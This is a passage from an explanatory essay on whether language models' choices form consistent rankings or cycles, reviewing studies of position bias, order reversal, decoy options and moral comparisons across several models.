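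More capable models may produce fewer cycles because their rankings are more consistent, but there are other possible explanations. A model's answers are partly random, so a model with weak preferences will produce some cycles by chance, and Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences. Less capable models may also choose based more on an option's position than on its content.

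### How the order of options creates cycles

Suppose a model always picks the first option. If an experimenter offers it A or B, then B or C, then C or A, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a cycle, although the model has no preference among the options. If the experimenter randomises the order within each pair, the model's choices are like coin tosses, and a quarter of the triples will still form cycles.

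A weaker habit can have the same effect even on a model with a consistent ranking. Suppose a model values A at 3 points, B at 2 and C at 1, but adds 1.5 points to whichever option comes first. It always chooses A over C, because the bonus is smaller than the 2-point difference between them, but in the other two pairs it chooses whichever option comes first. If B comes before A and C comes before B, the model chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle. If the order within each pair is random, this happens a quarter of the time, as often as if the model chose by coin toss.

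Some models' choices depend very strongly on the order of the options. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between work tasks, listing an option first multiplied its odds of being chosen by 257. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards the second option. Models that reason before answering were generally less biased.

Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis without the six models that would choose the same position at least 76% of the time when two questions were equally attractive. The correlation between capability and cycles weakened only slightly, to −0.60. But a correlation based on the models' rank order weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, and a correlation of that size could be due to chance. For work tasks, the correlation without strongly biased models was only −0.25, which could also be due to chance. The evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles is therefore fairly good for questions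 but weak for work tasks.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, since a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on the model. But someone who wants to know what the model prefers needs to separate the two causes, because a habit of picking the first option doesn't reflect a preference between the options.

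### Asking in both orders

Buchanan and Foster separated them by asking about each pair twice, with the options in opposite orders. Let v be the strength of a model's preference for A over B, and b its bias towards the first option, both measured on the scale of log odds. The log odds of choosing the first option are v + b when A comes first, and −v + b when B does. Subtracting the second number from the first and halving the result gives

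[(v + b) − (−v + b)] / 2 = v.

For example, if v is 1 and b is 2, the two numbers are 3 and 1. The model will usually choose the first option in both orders, but the calculation still shows that it prefers A.

The investments differed in expected return and risk. When one had a higher return and lower risk, every model with public weights chose it in both orders. When a higher return came with more risk, 14% of choices depended on position alone. That share rose to 42% for pairs designed to be about equally attractive. When the two investments were identical, nine of the 12 models chose one position at least 95% of the time on average.

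After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster took triples in which a model preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether it also preferred A to C. Choosing at random would give this result half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, at 86%, and four models were consistent every time. Some of this consistency came from easy comparisons, because in a third of the pairs one investment was better in both respects.

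The researchers also trained a small version of Llama to follow a formula for valuing investments, so they knew its intended ranking, which researchers never know when they study people. The formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the strength of the trained model's preferences, but five of the model's 120 relevant triples still formed cycles. A few cycles can therefore come from small departures from a consistent ranking.

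### Adding a third option

Buchanan and Foster then added a third investment that was worse than both of the others. This should not affect how a model compares the original two, but it changed their relative odds in every model. The average score corresponds to a change of about 17% in Llama 3.1 8B and by a factor of about 15 in Gemma 4.

Such a change does not always reverse the model's choice. If the odds of choosing A fall from 1,500:1 to 100:1, the model will still almost always choose A. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not. Adding an option is therefore most likely to produce a contradiction when a model chooses each of the original two about equally often.

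### Moral comparisons

Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing from earlier research with people. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrongdoing: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restricting someone's freedom, and offences against sanctity. The researchers arranged them in six sets by severity. Each set had one description of each kind, which made 21 pairs per set.

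A language model assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next in its answer. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they did not need to repeat questions to estimate how often a model would give each answer. With five models, six sets and two orders, they had 60 records to test.

In 36 of the 60 records, a single ranking matched the more likely answer in every pair. Wasson and colleagues consider this partial and unstable evidence of a ranking. But only about one in 400 possible patterns of answers to 21 pairs fits a single ranking, so these models were far from choosing at random.

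They may not have been ranking the acts, however. If an experimenter lists seven acts in a fixed order in every pair, a model that always picks the first one will appear to have a perfect ranking. Reversing every pair will then turn that ranking upside down. Something close to this happened with Llama 4 in the fifth set:

| Order of presentation | Worst to least bad, according to Llama 4 |
|---|---|
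| Original | Sanctity, physical harm, freedom, unfairness, authority, emotional harm, disloyalty |
| Reversed | Disloyalty, authority, emotional harm, unfairness, freedom, physical harm, sanctity |

Each record passes the test for a single ranking, but the model changed its answer in 20 of the 21 pairs. Position can therefore create a false ranking as well as a false cycle. Across all models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in three of its six sets.

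After the reversal, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each still had a cycle in the second set, among the same three acts: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy American products. The cycles seem to have run in the same direction both times, whereas a habit of choosing by position would have reversed them. Sampling error can't explain them either, because the researchers read the probabilities directly. These are the best candidates in the study for cyclic preferences, though a split of 51% to 49% is enough to count as a preference in this test.

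### Several rankings at once

A model might also draw on several transitive rankings, like the adviser whose favourite meeting place changed from day to day. Wasson and colleagues tested this by listing all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven acts and checking whether some weighted mixture of them would produce the 21 probabilities, since the triangle inequalities are not a sufficient test with seven acts. Only 13 of the 60 records passed.

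As with people, failing this test is weak evidence of a cycle. Two of GPT-5.2's records failed even though the choices in every pair matched a single ranking with a probability of at least 90%.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 records for each model, four of the five models passed both tests. Each of these four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 records did. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging and warn that averaging can make unstable answers look like a shared moral ranking.

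Yet Buchanan and Foster also combined answers from both orders to remove the effect of position. Unlike them, Wasson and colleagues averaged across six sets of different acts as well. Combining two versions of the same question can reveal a preference that position had hidden, but averaging over questions about different acts may produce a ranking that the model doesn't follow in any of them.

### Whether the answers belong to one agent

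Unlike a person or an animal, a model asked each question in a new session does not get tired or full, and it cannot learn from earlier questions or repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. Its underlying program also stays the same, so a change of taste over time cannot explain a cycle in its preferences.

But the sessions are separate, and none contains the whole cycle. This is like asking identical copies of a person one question each. Their answers show how such a person tends to respond, but no copy has contradicted itself. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's behaviour largely depends on the character it is imitating. If different questions prompt different characters, each character might have its own consistent ranking.

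Davidson's requirement that preferences form part of a larger pattern suggests testing whether a model's choices stay the same when only the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster tried three versions of their instructions. Gemma 2's transitivity score was 99% with the original wording but 89% with one of the alternatives. Asking models to explain their reasoning first did not help much. The bias towards the first option grew in three of the four models tested, and in the fourth it switched to the second option. Wasson and colleagues tested only answers given without reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that deliberate.

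A model that starts each session without memory is unusually exposed to a money pump, because it has no record of having already owned what a trader is offering. If the model is biased strongly enough towards the first option listed, a pump might work with only two options. The trader could list B first to make the model swap A for B, then list A first to make it swap back, charging a small fee each time. None of the three studies tried this. A model that owned one of the options, or had to pay a fee, might choose differently from one that was only asked to pick A or B.
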